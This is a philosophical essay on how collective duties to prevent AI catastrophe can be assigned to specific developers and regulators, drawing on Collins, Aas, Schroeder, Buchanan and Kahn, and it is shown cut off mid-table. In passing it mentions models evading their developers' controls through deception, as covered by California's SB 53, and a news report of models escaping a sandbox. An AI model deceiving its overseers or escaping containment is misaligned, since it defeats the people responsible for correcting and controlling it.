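# Assigning collective safety duties to named developers and regulators

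## What is a collective safety duty?

A collective safety duty is a duty to prevent serious harm that falls on several people or organisations together and that none of them can fulfil alone. Philosophers developed the idea for other cases, including climate change. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many people think that humanity, the AI industry, or the world's governments together ought to prevent catastrophes that AI systems could cause. Assignment turns that shared duty into specific ones by using a law, an agreement or a settled convention to give a particular task to a particular company or public body.

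Suppose that every AI company and every government sincerely agrees that AI must never help anyone start a pandemic. One widely used model still goes untested for this danger because its developer assumed that a government institute would run the test, the institute assumed that the developer had run it, and rival companies thought it was none of their business. Nobody lied or broke a promise. If the model then helps to cause a disaster, it is fair to say that all of them failed, but that answer gives none of them anything definite to do. "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it," the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) concluded about large organisations in *Designing Responsibility*.

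### Which companies, and which catastrophes

Most proposals for assigning the duty start with frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models above a legal threshold, usually set by computing power. California passed a law on these companies, SB 53, in 2025. State Assembly staff who analysed the bill described its targets as the developers of the most powerful and expensive models.

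Grey and Segerie (2025) sort the dangers of AI by cause in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Misuse is the use of AI to do harm, for instance to build a biological weapon. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Systemic risks arise from the way AI spreads through economies and governments, even if no single system malfunctions. "Catastrophe" has no single meaning, but Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allows recovery, and "existential" for harm that does not allow recovery.

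Legislators have set the threshold far lower, at mass casualties or very large damage, and the figures differ from law to law. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" from a frontier developer's activities. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), these include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and indicates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Definitions like this suit misuse and misalignment better than systemic risk, where Grey and Segerie find responsibility spread across many actors. Such laws therefore probably don't cover part of what people mean by "preventing an AI catastrophe".

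### Duties and their bearers

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, held that we call something a person's duty only if we think others could rightly exact it, as a creditor exacts a debt. The pressure may come from the law, from other people's opinion or from the person's own conscience. We admire people for plenty of other conduct, and wish for more of it, but do not think them bound to it. Much talk of AI safety as everybody's duty fits this test poorly, because it is hard to say what anyone could exact from whom.

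A duty-bearer is the person or organisation that must perform a duty. Some duty-bearers are group agents, which are groups with their own procedure for making decisions. States and companies with boards are group agents, but "the AI industry" and humanity are not, because neither has such a procedure. Stephanie Collins, in *Group duties*, holds that only groups with a decision-making procedure can bear duties, though other philosophers disagree.

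*Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* (Björnsson 2019) illustrates a shared duty with a case in which a sudden offshore wind carries fifteen children out to sea while three adults watch. An adult who swims out can save one child, but two adults can save all fifteen by dragging a nearby lifeboat into the water. It seems plain that the three adults together have an obligation to save all the children, and that no single adult has that obligation, because none could do it alone. Preventing an AI catastrophe has the same form, since a careful developer cannot stop a disaster that begins with a competitor's model, and a careful government cannot stop one that begins abroad.

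The beach case is simpler than AI in one important respect, because everyone there can see that the boat will float. Björnsson also describes a version in which the boat looks leaky and each adult is the parent of one of the children. By trying to save all the children, a parent might lose the chance to save their own. If joining the attempt would be permissible but not required for each parent, the group no longer seems to have an obligation to save everyone. By the same reasoning, the case for a collective duty to prevent AI catastrophes is stronger where people know which measures work than where they are guessing.

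### Perfect and imperfect duties

Duties also differ in how much choice they leave. Schroeder, in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, contrasts repaying a loan with giving to charity. The borrower owes an exact sum to a particular person, often on a particular day. The duty of charity requires us to give something, but doesn't specify how much or to whom. Philosophers call repaying the loan a perfect duty and giving to charity an imperfect one.

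The labels have a tangled history. An article on Kant, *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (2022), separates three distinctions that have gone under the same two names:

- For the natural lawyers of the seventeenth century, perfect duties were essential to the existence of society, and imperfect ones merely improved it. Enforcement followed the same line. Samuel Pufendorf, in a passage that Liberty Matters' *On Duty Perfect and Imperfect* quotes, allowed people to go to court, or even to war, for what others owed them by perfect right. Imperfect claims depended on conscience.
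- Kant asked what goes wrong when everyone adopts a principle. Universal false promising is incoherent, because the liar relies on the very practice that the lie undermines, so the duty not to lie in this way is perfect. A world in which nobody helps anybody is conceivable, but a person can endorse it only by special pleading, counting their own needs and ignoring everyone else's. The duty to help is therefore imperfect.
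- Modern liberals use "perfect" for duties that are important, precise and strict, and "imperfect" for duties that are less important, vague and permissive.

The choice of definition matters because assignment amounts to turning an imperfect duty into perfect ones, which is impossible on Kant's criteria. No statute can change which kind of contradiction a principle produces, so *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* treats the idea of conversion as absurd. From here on, this report uses the terms in a sense close to the modern liberal one, but without ranking the duties by importance. A perfect duty requires a specific act from a specific bearer, so that others can identify a breach, while an imperfect duty leaves open how much to do, when, or for whom. The duty to prevent an AI catastrophe is imperfect in this sense, even though it is about as important as duties get.

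Imperfect duties, such as charity, are supposed to leave us some freedom over how much we do. Schroeder questions how this freedom can fit with having a duty at all. A duty is something we must do, so there has to be a minimum below which we have failed. If I may always give less money, charity requires nothing of me. If there is a sum I may not go below, my duty is simply to give that sum, and the freedom is gone. The same problem arises with safety testing. Whether a developer tests for a thousand hours, for ten or not at all, it can say that the duty to prevent catastrophe never required more. Schroeder's solution is to treat duties such as beneficence as belonging primarily to groups. If that is right, it would explain why the same duties so often turn out to be both collective and imperfect.

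### Responsibility, blame and liability

After an accident, "Who was responsible?" is usually a question about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) notes that most philosophers who write about group responsibility have blame in mind. More recently, interest has grown in forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what an agent can reasonably be expected to do about a harm, whether or not the agent caused it. In *The collective responsibilities of science*, Politi (2024) divides forward-looking responsibility into preventing future harms and bringing about positive changes. Politi also points out that it is connected to blame, since we often blame people for failing to carry out their duties.

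Assigning a safety duty means deciding who must prevent a harm before it occurs. For the worst outcomes, assigning responsibility afterward would be of little use because, as Grey and Segerie observe, humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe.

Legal liability is a separate matter, because a court can make a company pay a fine or damages whatever anyone thinks of its moral character. Thompson argues that this would hold even if organisations were not moral agents, because fines would still deter and compensation would still reach victims. A company that has done nothing wrong can therefore still have a duty to test its models, and it may have to pay for harm that nobody thinks it culpably caused.

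### Many hands

One obstacle to waiting for a disaster and then punishing whoever caused it is the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this problem in the modern state, where so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, traced the same difficulty through the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the financial crisis that began in 2007.

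Some of the difficulty comes from bad excuses. People in organisations often say that if they had not done something, someone else would have. Thompson replies that an excuse which clears one person also clears each of the others, leaving no one responsible. A developer who argues that a rival would have released the same model anyway is making this excuse, and the rival can make it too.

Rejecting the excuse has limits, however. Thompson concedes that even if we identified every engineer's shortcut and every executive's negligence behind an oil spill, their combined faults would seem small compared with the damage.

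AI can worsen the problem of many hands, in which there are too many candidates for blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the problem to systems in which several AI agents, programs that act with some independence, work together. The result may depend on a developer's standing instructions, a user's request, text that the model generated, the output of software tools and the behaviour of other agents. Such systems also suffer from what Andreas Matthias in 2004 called a responsibility gap. A learning machine can behave in ways that its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, and then nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) includes a warning that responsibility for autonomous agents, some of which may have no identifiable human owner, could become too diffuse to have any force.

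These are mainly problems about blame after the event, and a duty assigned in advance avoids many of them. Requiring a developer to run a particular test does not depend on proving that it controlled a particular output. In Thompson's own remedy, for example, an organisation appoints overseers beforehand to find and correct its structural faults. If they neglect this task, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. Thompson acknowledges the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people.

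### Prevention as a public good

The problem of many hands makes a failure hard to trace. Safety work may also go undone because the absence of an AI catastrophe is what economists call a public good, a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. A lighthouse is the textbook example. If one company's research averts a disaster, companies that spent nothing are protected too.

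Suppose there are *n* companies. A piece of safety work costs *c* to the company that does it and lowers every company's expected losses, including its own, by *b*. If *c* is more than *b* but less than *nb*, the companies gain as a group, but the one that does the work loses, so no company has a selfish reason to do it. For example, if the work costs $10 million and lowers the expected losses of ten companies by $3 million each, the group gets $30 million of benefit, but the company that paid is $7 million worse off. Each company would do better to wait for another to act, which economists call free riding. This calculation leaves out benefits to people outside the industry, so the real shortfall in safety work is larger.

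Competition makes the problem worse. Grey and Segerie describe a race in which one company cuts its safety testing to get ahead and the others cut theirs to keep up. They all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, and their relative positions barely change. A company that stays careful pays for the safety work and also falls behind its competitors.

There is some evidence that the industry underinvests in safety. In the Future of Life Institute's safety index for summer 2025, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, none of seven leading companies got better than a D for its planning against existential risk. This evidence is hard to interpret, because free riding and not knowing how to plan for such a risk would both lead to low grades.

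Grey and Segerie compare AI with the drug industry, where competition is fierce but races to the bottom on safety are rare. They credit approval rules, liability and cautious buyers, which together raised the minimum safety standard for every firm. The comparison is more encouraging about rules than about markets. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and they or their doctors can switch to another maker, but a catastrophe from one company's model could harm people who never bought anything from it.

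### Four blanks

A duty helps against free riding and the problem of many hands only if it specifies who must act, what they must do, to what standard, and who may demand it. One of Schroeder's examples of a perfect duty is giving Mary $500 on Monday to repay a loan. The borrower must pay the full sum by Monday, and Mary may demand it. A duty to "prevent an AI catastrophe" specifies none of these four things.

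Several parties could be responsible for a collective safety duty, including the developer that trained the model, the firm that built a product on it, the cloud company that rented out the computers, and the regulator. Each could do something to meet the duty, but each can also say that the others should do it.

What they must do is just as open. Prevention might mean testing for dangerous abilities, protecting a model from theft, delaying a release or reporting near misses, which are different jobs requiring different skills. Buchanan (1996), in *Perfecting Imperfect Duties*, observed that when businesses pursue duties of this kind without coordination, they duplicate some efforts and leave gaps elsewhere. Defining the task precisely also makes it easier to say who is responsible. Thompson notes that if we describe an oil spill as environmental harm, we may find no individual who caused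 it, whereas "the failure to take usual safety precautions in drilling the well" points towards particular people. But defining the task is not enough. The commission that investigated the 2001 attacks proposed specific reforms but, Thompson complains, often did not say who should carry them out.

The duty also needs a standard for how much risk reduction is enough, because nobody can reduce the risk to zero. Lawmakers could set a number, such as a maximum probability of some harm, or use a phrase like "reasonable care" and let courts work out its meaning case by case. Without a standard, a developer could run one small test and truthfully report that it had worked on prevention.

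The last blank is easy to overlook because an AI catastrophe threatens everyone, so everyone seems entitled to complain. Mill thought that a perfect obligation, unlike an imperfect one, gives some particular person a right to its performance. A shared interest in safety does not settle who may inspect a company's test results or take it to court. A regulator, an injured person, or an employee with inside knowledge could hold that power, and each would use it very differently. In the case of the untested model, nobody had the standing to ask the developer for its test results, so nobody found out that it had none.

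## Who holds the duty before anyone has been named?

Suppose five AI companies make all the world's most capable models, and no government regulates them. Each company could install a safeguard that stops its models from helping anyone design a pandemic virus. The safeguard works only if all five install it, because a user turned away by four companies can go to the fifth. No company can free-ride on the others, because if it opts out, everyone loses the protection. But a company that installs the safeguard alone pays for it and loses some customers without protecting anyone.

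Most people would say that the five companies ought to install the safeguard. No single company can have a duty to make it work, because none controls the other four. The duty might instead belong to the five together, to the AI industry, or to humanity, but philosophers disagree about whether such groups can have duties. Those who say they cannot usually rely on the agency objection.

### The agency objection

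1. Only agents can have duties. (An agent is anything that can decide and act, such as a person, a company or a state.)
2. Humanity and the AI industry are not agents.
3. So neither humanity nor the AI industry has a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. The claim that only agents can have duties usually rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, and only agents can act.

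Stephanie Collins's *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* compares two cases that show why agency might matter. In 1979 an Air New Zealand jet crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people, and the official inquiry mainly blamed the fatal mistake on "incompetent administrative airline procedures". In the second case, millions of people who drive and fly do serious harm together by warming the climate, although each contributes very little. In both cases the group has done harm that someone should remedy, but perhaps no member has done enough to owe the remedy. Air New Zealand, unlike "polluters", has a board that can decide to change its procedures.

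Even if the objection is right and the five companies have no duties as a group, each company is an agent and can have duties of its own. The question is then what those duties are.

### Three kinds of group

Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, accepts that only agents can have duties, and sorts groups by how they are organised:

- A *collective* is a group agent whose decision-making procedure works more or less rationally and can take account of moral considerations. The United Kingdom is a collective.
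- The members of a *coalition* openly share a goal and tend to respond to one another in pursuing it, but they have no such procedure. Environmentalists and the oil lobby are coalitions.
- A *combination* is any other set of agents, such as humanity, the international community or the people in a particular pub.

Only collectives can have duties in their own right. When a politician says that the international community must bring peace to Syria, Collins thinks the charitable reading is that each member has a duty to take steps towards peace, adjusting them to what the other members do. Collins calls these coordination duties.

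It is unclear whether the five companies are a coalition or only a combination. Collins denies that bankers are a coalition, because each banker may want only their own bank to survive. Likewise, two tennis players who both want to win do not share a goal, because each wants a different person to win. If each AI company mainly wants its own models to have the best reputation for safety, the five are only a combination. But Collins also observes that everyone in a café tacitly shares the goal that no bomb goes off there. The five companies could similarly be a coalition for avoiding a pandemic, while competing over everything else, if they all wanted to avoid one and were disposed to work together on it.

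If the companies form a coalition, each should presume that the others will do their parts and then do its own. If they form a combination, each has to ask what it should do by itself, given what it expects from the rest, and a company that expects little will often conclude that it should do nothing.

A group needs to meet only three conditions to become a collective. Its members must commit themselves, at least tacitly, to abide by its decisions. Its decision procedure must draw on their views and not just be one member's own way of deciding. The members must also carry out the decisions in the group's name. Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on pizza for lunch probably qualify, and on Collins's account, companies that fix prices together may too. Firms that can run a cartel could presumably agree on a safeguard. Once the five companies had a procedure for deciding about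 it, they could have the duty as a group. Until then, each has what philosophers call a duty to collectivise, which means taking steps towards a joint solution, usually by helping to set up such a procedure.

Holly Lawford-Smith also denies that unorganised groups have duties, but she holds that individuals should become more responsive to one another, so that they can coordinate when needed, and should help to form organised groups. The first steps often take little effort. Each of the five companies could tell its rivals that it is willing to install the safeguard if they are, try to persuade the reluctant ones, and act once enough of them have signalled that they will follow.

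The wording of the signal matters. If every company promises to install the safeguard once the other four have done so, all five promises can be sincere and no company will install it. In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas (2015) takes up the philosopher Robert Goodin's point that "I will if you will" may not be enough. Each must also be willing to act because the others are conditionally willing. A joint promise to switch the safeguard on at noon on 1 March would solve the problem.

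Both views are unsatisfying in one way. If the companies do nothing and a pandemic follows, Collins and Lawford-Smith can say that each company failed to organise, signal or persuade, but not that the five companies breached a duty to prevent the pandemic, even though that seems to be what went wrong.

### Can a duty fall on everyone?

In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Bill Wringe argues that a duty can fall on all of humanity. He distinguishes the subject of a duty, who has it, from the addressee, who must be able to receive the demand and act on it. Wringe accepts that every duty needs an addressee but denies that the addressee has to be the subject. The five companies could therefore have the duty together even though they have no group mind to address, because the duty requires something of each company and each has a board that can be addressed.

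In *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'*, Wringe answers the remaining argument, from "ought implies can", by saying that the usual version of the principle does not suit cases in which several agents do something together without forming a further agent. For example, five people can carry a piano downstairs without the group being a sixth agent that carries it. The same seems to apply to putting safeguards in place.

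In a passage that Aas quotes, Wringe holds that each member of a group has a *pro tanto* duty (one that weightier considerations can override) to do its part in any set of actions that would fulfil the group's duty. The safeguard works only if all five companies install it. On this view, then, each company has some duty to install it even if it knows that the others will refuse. Aas sees no reason to believe in duties that would be pointless to fulfil.

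Aas also objects to Wringe's suggestion that we should count some groups as agents because they have obligations. If we reason that way, we can no longer reject a supposed duty by pointing out that the group is unable to act. For example, if someone claimed that left-handed people have a duty to end war, nobody could reply that left-handed people have no way of doing so. The objection seems stronger against duties held by humanity than against a duty held by five companies, which could plainly act together if they chose.

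Anne Schwenkenbecher defends joint duties differently. Aas reports that Schwenkenbecher once accepted that only agents can have duties, but allowed that unorganised people can have a joint ability to act. Schwenkenbecher's more recent work concerns how the members of such a group should reason. An agent reasoning in I-mode asks how best to respond to whatever the others will do, while one reasoning in We-mode asks what the group should do and then works out its own part. In *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024), Vuko Andrić presents Schwenkenbecher as grounding the group's duty in its members' duties to reason in We-mode.

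A variation on the example shows what We-mode adds. Suppose a strong safeguard blocks 90 per cent of dangerous requests and a weak one blocks 50 per cent, but each is useless unless all five companies install the same one. A company that expects its rivals to choose the weak safeguard does best to choose it too. Since every company is in the same position, I-mode reasoning alone cannot rule out all five settling on the weak one. In We-mode the choice is easy, because the companies together do better with the strong safeguard and each can see its part.

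We-mode reasoning adds less when only one safeguard is available. Campbell and Torpman note in their preface that the two kinds of reasoning can lead to the same result, especially when every contribution is crucial, as it is here. We-mode reasoning also can't make a rival trustworthy. A company may reason correctly about what "we" should do, install the safeguard, and then find that a competitor was thinking only about market share. In the same collection, Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen argue that a cooperative stance may not be mandatory once it carries realistic costs.

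### Readiness to act

Aas accepts that only agents can act, but asks first whether a group can act and counts it as an agent if it can. Collins instead looks first for an organised agent and, finding none, concludes that the group cannot act. For example, some strangers on a beach can save a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. They shout to each other, link arms and pull the swimmer out. None of them tried to save the swimmer alone, which would have been hopeless, so Aas concludes that the strangers tried together and succeeded.

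The next problem is what each member owes when it doesn't know whether the others will join in. Lawford-Smith's earlier account requires a member to do its part unless it reasonably believes that too few others will do theirs. Aas tests this on Caligula's bodyguards, who could remove the Roman emperor only by assassinating him together and could not safely discuss it. Each guard knows the others may well be willing, so none can reasonably believe they will refuse. Yet it would be harsh to insist that any particular guard draw his sword first, since he will die horribly if nobody follows.

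In a second version, some of the guards would lose their nerve if an attempt began. All of them are equally uncertain about their colleagues, but only those who were not ready to act have done wrong. Aas concludes that each member has a duty to be ready to do its part once it is sufficiently certain that the others will do theirs.

One of the five companies has built and tested the safeguard, and has told its rivals that it will activate it on any date they agree. Another has done nothing and hopes that nobody asks. Neither has activated the safeguard, so the public would see no difference between their products, but on this account only the second company has failed in its duty.

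A group then has a duty to do something, Aas proposes, if and only if two conditions hold: its members ought to be ready in this way, and their readiness would make it sufficiently likely that the group would act. Aas calls this a conjecture and turns it into three questions:

- Are enough of the members able to form the necessary intentions? If most of the people on the beach can't swim, the answer may be no.
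- Do they have sufficient reason to form them, given their other duties? Sharks in the water could change the answer.
- If they did form them, would the group be likely enough to act? Willing swimmers who share no language might still fail to organise a rescue.

For the five companies, the answer to all three is probably yes. They have engineers, the harm is grave, and their executives can contact one another. They would therefore have a duty as a group before any of them had started organising. For humanity, the last question is much harder. Aas is open to the idea that even the people of the world might have duties together, but eight billion people could all be willing to prevent a catastrophe and still have no way to act together.

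Aas says that how certain someone must be to count as "sufficiently certain" depends on the context, especially on what happens to someone who acts alone. A simple calculation suggests that the threshold for the companies should be low. Suppose that installing the safeguard costs a company $10 million, that full adoption would prevent expected harm worth $1 billion to the world, and that the company gives each of its four rivals an independent probability *p* of joining in. The chance that all four join is *p*⁴, so the company can expect to prevent *p*⁴ × $1 billion of harm, which exceeds the cost whenever *p* is above about 32 per cent.

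If companies should bear costs that are smaller than the harm they can expect to prevent, this one should install the safeguard even though it thinks each rival will probably refuse. It is unrealistic to assume that the companies decide independently, because they watch each other. One company's public refusal could bring *p* for the others close to zero, while a public start could raise it. Still, a guard who misjudges his colleagues loses his life, whereas a company that misjudges its rivals loses some money and can switch the safeguard off again.

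Andrić raises a difficulty for any account that builds a group's duty out of its members' duties. If the companies have a joint duty because each ought to be ready to help fulfil that joint duty, the explanation is circular. Andrić doubts that we can avoid the circularity just by saying that each ought to be ready because installing the safeguard would have the best results, since an action can have the best results and still be more than duty requires. This is a real difficulty for the general theory, but I suspect it matters less where inaction risks mass death and the remedy is affordable, because the best action is then likely to be required too.

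### Responsibility without a breached duty

Niels de Haan takes a stricter view than Aas of which groups can have duties. In *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, de Haan (2023) argues that organised groups may have them, but groups that merely share a purpose cannot, because they lack a necessary kind of control over updating their goals. On this view, five companies that all happened to want the safeguard would not have a duty as a group.

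De Haan (2020) argues in *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* that a group which is not an agent can be collectively responsible without having violated a collective duty. Lawford-Smith finds the opposing view compelling, and it is a natural one: a group can be responsible for a disaster only if the same group breached a duty. If De Haan is right, we could hold the five companies responsible together for the pandemic, even if the only duties that anyone breached were each company's own duties to signal, organise or get ready.

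That removes much of what was unsatisfying about denying that unorganised groups have duties. But it helps only with judgments after the event, and a board deciding what to do next week still needs to know what its own company's duties are.

### The duty to build something that can act

On most of these views, a company that cannot make the safeguard work alone should help create an arrangement that can. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2023) gives the fullest account of this duty. Kahn discusses harms such as climate change, which arise when many people's uncoordinated actions combine and which are worse than the sum of the wrongs we can attribute to each person. Kahn argues that individuals facing such a harm have a duty to work with others towards a governing body that will prevent it reliably, fairly and efficiently.

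Kahn gives several reasons for preferring a governing body to individuals acting separately on conscience. It can divide the work in complicated ways and share the burden. More people will comply, some because they accept its authority and others because they fear its penalties, and each can be more confident that their own effort won't be wasted. It can also choose one rule where several would do, which would settle whether to use the strong safeguard or the weak one.

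The five companies' duty might be to found a joint standards body or to ask a government to create a regulator. Kahn recommends first investigating which institutions already exist and whether reforming them would be better than starting again. Kahn admits that governing bodies can abuse their power, and that vested interests may make reform very difficult in the short run. With only five companies, the people who must organise are largely the same people who have vested interests.

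A coordination duty requires a company to take steps towards coordination, but not to succeed. A company that drafts and circulates a common standard has not failed in this duty merely because its rivals ignored it. This is fair to the company, but it makes the duty to collectivise an imperfect one, which does not specify how many meetings are enough or which company should call the first. *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group* (De Haan and Schwenkenbecher, 2024) examines the same puzzle for citizens who ought to create just institutions. Under what the paper calls the Simple View, the citizenry holds the duty and each citizen must do their part, but it is unclear what one citizen's part in founding an institution would be. So someone needs to be named even before there is a body that could name them.

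### Restraint in the meantime

Institutions take years to build, and a dangerous model might be ready for release next month. Kahn therefore adds an interim duty of restraint, which applies when serious harm is imminent and a collective solution is unlikely to arrive in time. People must then avoid the kind of action that would help cause the harm, as long as such restraint could still help prevent it. For an AI company, this would mean not releasing a model without the safeguard.

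Kahn adapts this duty from the philosopher Julia Nefsky and defends it against a less demanding principle drawn from Derek Parfit, which would restrain only the smallest group able to prevent the harm. For example, three chemicals might be harmless separately but form a deadly gas when they meet in a lake. Twenty people release the first chemical, thirty the second and forty the third. Parfit's principle would restrain only the twenty, while Nefsky's would restrain all ninety. Kahn prefers Nefsky's because it shares the burden more fairly and is safer. If the duty falls only on the twenty, the gas forms if even one of them ignores it. If it falls on all ninety, any one of the three groups can prevent the gas, provided all its members hold back.

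Kahn's argument from safety was designed for cases in which some people can break the rule without ruining the result. Here, the safeguard works only if all five companies take part, so both principles restrain all of them, and one defector is enough to defeat either principle.

The duty applies only while restraint could still help. Suppose that one of the five companies publishes an unguarded model that anyone can download and nobody can recall. If that model is as dangerous as anything the other four could release, their restraint can no longer prevent the harm, and their duty lapses. Until the fifth company decides to publish, the others still have the duty. Every company therefore has a commercial reason to announce that the race is already lost, and the others should ask for evidence before they believe it.

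Kahn holds that the interim duty ends once a fair and effective governing body exists. The companies' duties would then be to carry out the tasks the body assigned to them and to keep checking that it did its job.

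## How does a shared duty become a specific one?

Suppose the five companies set up a joint body, or persuade a government to create a regulator. They can now make decisions together, but engineers can't act on a decision to "prevent an AI catastrophe" until somebody turns it into specific duties. The philosopher Allen Buchanan thought businesses could often do this themselves, by agreement. Others have given the main role to institutions with authority over the parties.

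### Businesses acting together

A company can sincerely accept that it ought to help prevent catastrophes and still do almost nothing, because this is an imperfect duty, one that never calls for any particular act. Buchanan pointed out that this problem differs from a moral dilemma, where a manager doesn't know which of two duties should take priority, and from temptation, where a manager knows the duty not to pay a bribe but may break it anyway. His remedy is for companies to "perfect" the duty by agreeing on definite obligations, and he lists five benefits of doing so.

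An agreement reduces the temptation to be lax. A developer that intends to test its models for dangerous abilities can keep putting the tests off until after the next release without ever clearly failing. If developers agree to test before every release, one that skips a test knows it has broken the agreement.

Coordination also removes gaps and duplication. Five companies with ten testers each might all check whether their models help with biological weapons, the best-known danger, while nobody checks for help with attacks on power grids. If the companies divided the work, the same fifty people could cover both.

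Some work is useless below a certain size. Suppose a laboratory study of how much a model helps a novice grow a virus costs $20 million, and each of the five companies is willing to spend $5 million. No company could complete the study alone, but their combined $25 million would cover it.

Assurance matters to companies that would do their share if they could trust their competitors to do the same. Suppose a company values a world in which all five pause a risky line of research at 10, and a world in which all five carry on at 4. Pausing alone is worth 0, because the company loses customers and nobody is safer. If carrying on while the others pause is worth 7, a company that trusts the others will pause too, so an agreement that creates trust solves the problem. If it is worth 13, perhaps because the only company still working would take a commanding lead, each company does best to carry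 on whether or not the others pause. Buchanan's argument covers companies that want to comply if others do, but an agreement needs penalties to make the rest comply.

Finally, Buchanan expects companies to contribute more when they think the burden is fairly shared. He cites research by W. Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne, who found that subsidiaries of multinational companies comply more readily with a global strategy when they think it was set fairly. This is only weak support because subsidiaries, unlike rival companies, answer to a parent company.

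One of Buchanan's examples of a perfected duty comes from a March 1994 conference on access to computers for disabled people, which recommended a "Seal of Accessibility" for products that met specific requirements. A duty to "make technology accessible" has no natural stopping point, but the seal has definite requirements, and buyers can see whether a product meets them.

Buchanan also saw a limit to what one industry can take on, because investors may take their money elsewhere if other industries don't accept similarly costly obligations. He thought agreements across the whole economy were usually too difficult, so an industry should allow for this risk when deciding how much to take on. That is sensible for charity, where half the effort does roughly half the good. But some safeguards against catastrophe do nothing until they reach a threshold, so an industry that reduces its obligations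 to please investors could end up paying for measures that don't work. It is also odd to let AI developers decide how much they owe, as a business decides how generous to be, when they create much of the danger themselves.

### Institutions that allocate duties

Onora O'Neill approaches duties through the rights of the people they are owed to. If I have a right not to be assaulted, everyone has a duty not to assault me, and if somebody hits me, I know who breached it. A right to food is different because someone has to supply the food. Until an institution settles who that is, a hungry person has nobody in particular to claim it from. Joel Feinberg called such claims "manifesto rights", and O'Neill worries that people are promised something no one is bound to deliver.

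Only some AI safety duties are shared and need to be assigned. Every developer already has a duty not to release a model that it knows will help people make nerve agents, and each can fulfil that duty alone. But someone also has to watch for incidents across the whole industry and test models whose makers can't afford to. If nobody assigns this work, the people it would protect have no one to complain to.

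Henry Shue, writing in 1988, gave two reasons for putting institutions between the people who have rights and the people who have duties. Institutions are more efficient, as Buchanan's examples also suggest, and they allow what Shue called respite. An engineer who believes that preventing catastrophe is her personal responsibility never feels free to stop working, because there is always more to check. If a regulator and a staffed safety team share the work, she can finish her shift with a clear conscience. Where no suitable institution exists, Shue thought people have a duty to help create one.

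Robert Goodin argued, also in 1988, that special duties are general duties assigned to particular people for efficiency. Hospital patients do better when each has their own doctor than when every doctor spends a little time on every patient. The doctor's special duty derives entirely from the general duty to care for the sick, so if the doctor fails to turn up, the rest of the hospital has to care for the patient. Goodin likewise thought that refugees whom no state protects become the responsibility of all states. An AI model that anyone can download is in a similar position if its developer has gone bankrupt.

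O'Neill and Goodin differ in emphasis, and this matters to a company that a new law does not mention. If the law creates the duty, the company owes nothing, but if the law only shares out a duty that everybody already had, the company has a residual duty. A residual duty is what the other members of a group still owe after one of them has been assigned a task.

### Plans and backup plans

Schroeder argues that unassigned duties seem so vague because the group hasn't yet chosen its plans for meeting them. Anyone with an obligation needs a plan for meeting it and a backup in case the plan fails. Someone who sets off for the bank to repay a loan and finds the road closed has to look for another route. A group needs plans too, and its backup must include what to do when some members don't do their part. Until the group has chosen these plans, there is no fact about any particular member's share.

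A group cannot always form a plan by adding up its members' opinions. Suppose all five companies agree that they must adopt at least one of three measures. Two favour outside testing, two favour stronger security and one favours a delay, and each thinks the other measures unnecessary. If they vote on each measure separately, testing and security each lose three to two, and delay loses four to one. Each company has been consistent, but the group has rejected all three measures after unanimously agreeing to adopt at least one. Schroeder draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit to argue that the members need some process of discussion and revision to resolve this inconsistency.

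What a member must do then depends on how well the group has organised itself:

- If the group has reasonable plans, each member should follow them, including the backup plan when others fail.
- If its plans are useless or grossly unfair, Schroeder inclines to the view that members should ignore them. He gives the example of a majority that votes to make a small middle-class minority pay for the whole police force. But he admits that people may sometimes have to obey unjust laws.
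- If it has no plan, a member must do whatever every reasonable plan would ask of it, and has some freedom about the rest.

Schroeder uses two children drowning in a pond to show what happens when there is no plan. Megan saves one, while Nick walks past. Nobody has agreed on a backup plan, but only Megan is there to help, so every reasonable plan has her save the second child. Famine relief is different because there are many reasonable ways to make up for people who don't give, and some require little more of Megan. A developer that finds its own model loose on the internet is like Megan at the pond, and must try to stop the model whether or not any law requires it. Whether that developer must also help pay for a national testing laboratory depends on how the cost is to be shared, which nobody has decided yet.

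Liam Murphy denies that we must do more when others ignore their duties, and he accepts the unwelcome result that Megan is permitted to leave the second child. Schroeder only assumes that groups can have duties that don't reduce to their members' duties, and he does not try to show that any group has a duty of beneficence. Someone who agrees with Collins that only organised groups can have duties will not extend Schroeder's account to the AI industry as it stands.

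### From prevention to a report within 15 days

Part of California's SB 53 is a good example of a shared duty made specific. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Getting from a general aim to a duty this specific takes five steps, though legislators need not take them in this order.

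| Step | The duty at that point |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Prevent an AI catastrophe. |
| Break the aim into tasks | Warn others when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. |
| Choose a bearer | Each frontier developer must give the warning about its own models. |
| Fix a standard | It must report every critical safety incident, as the law defines it, within 15 days of discovery. |
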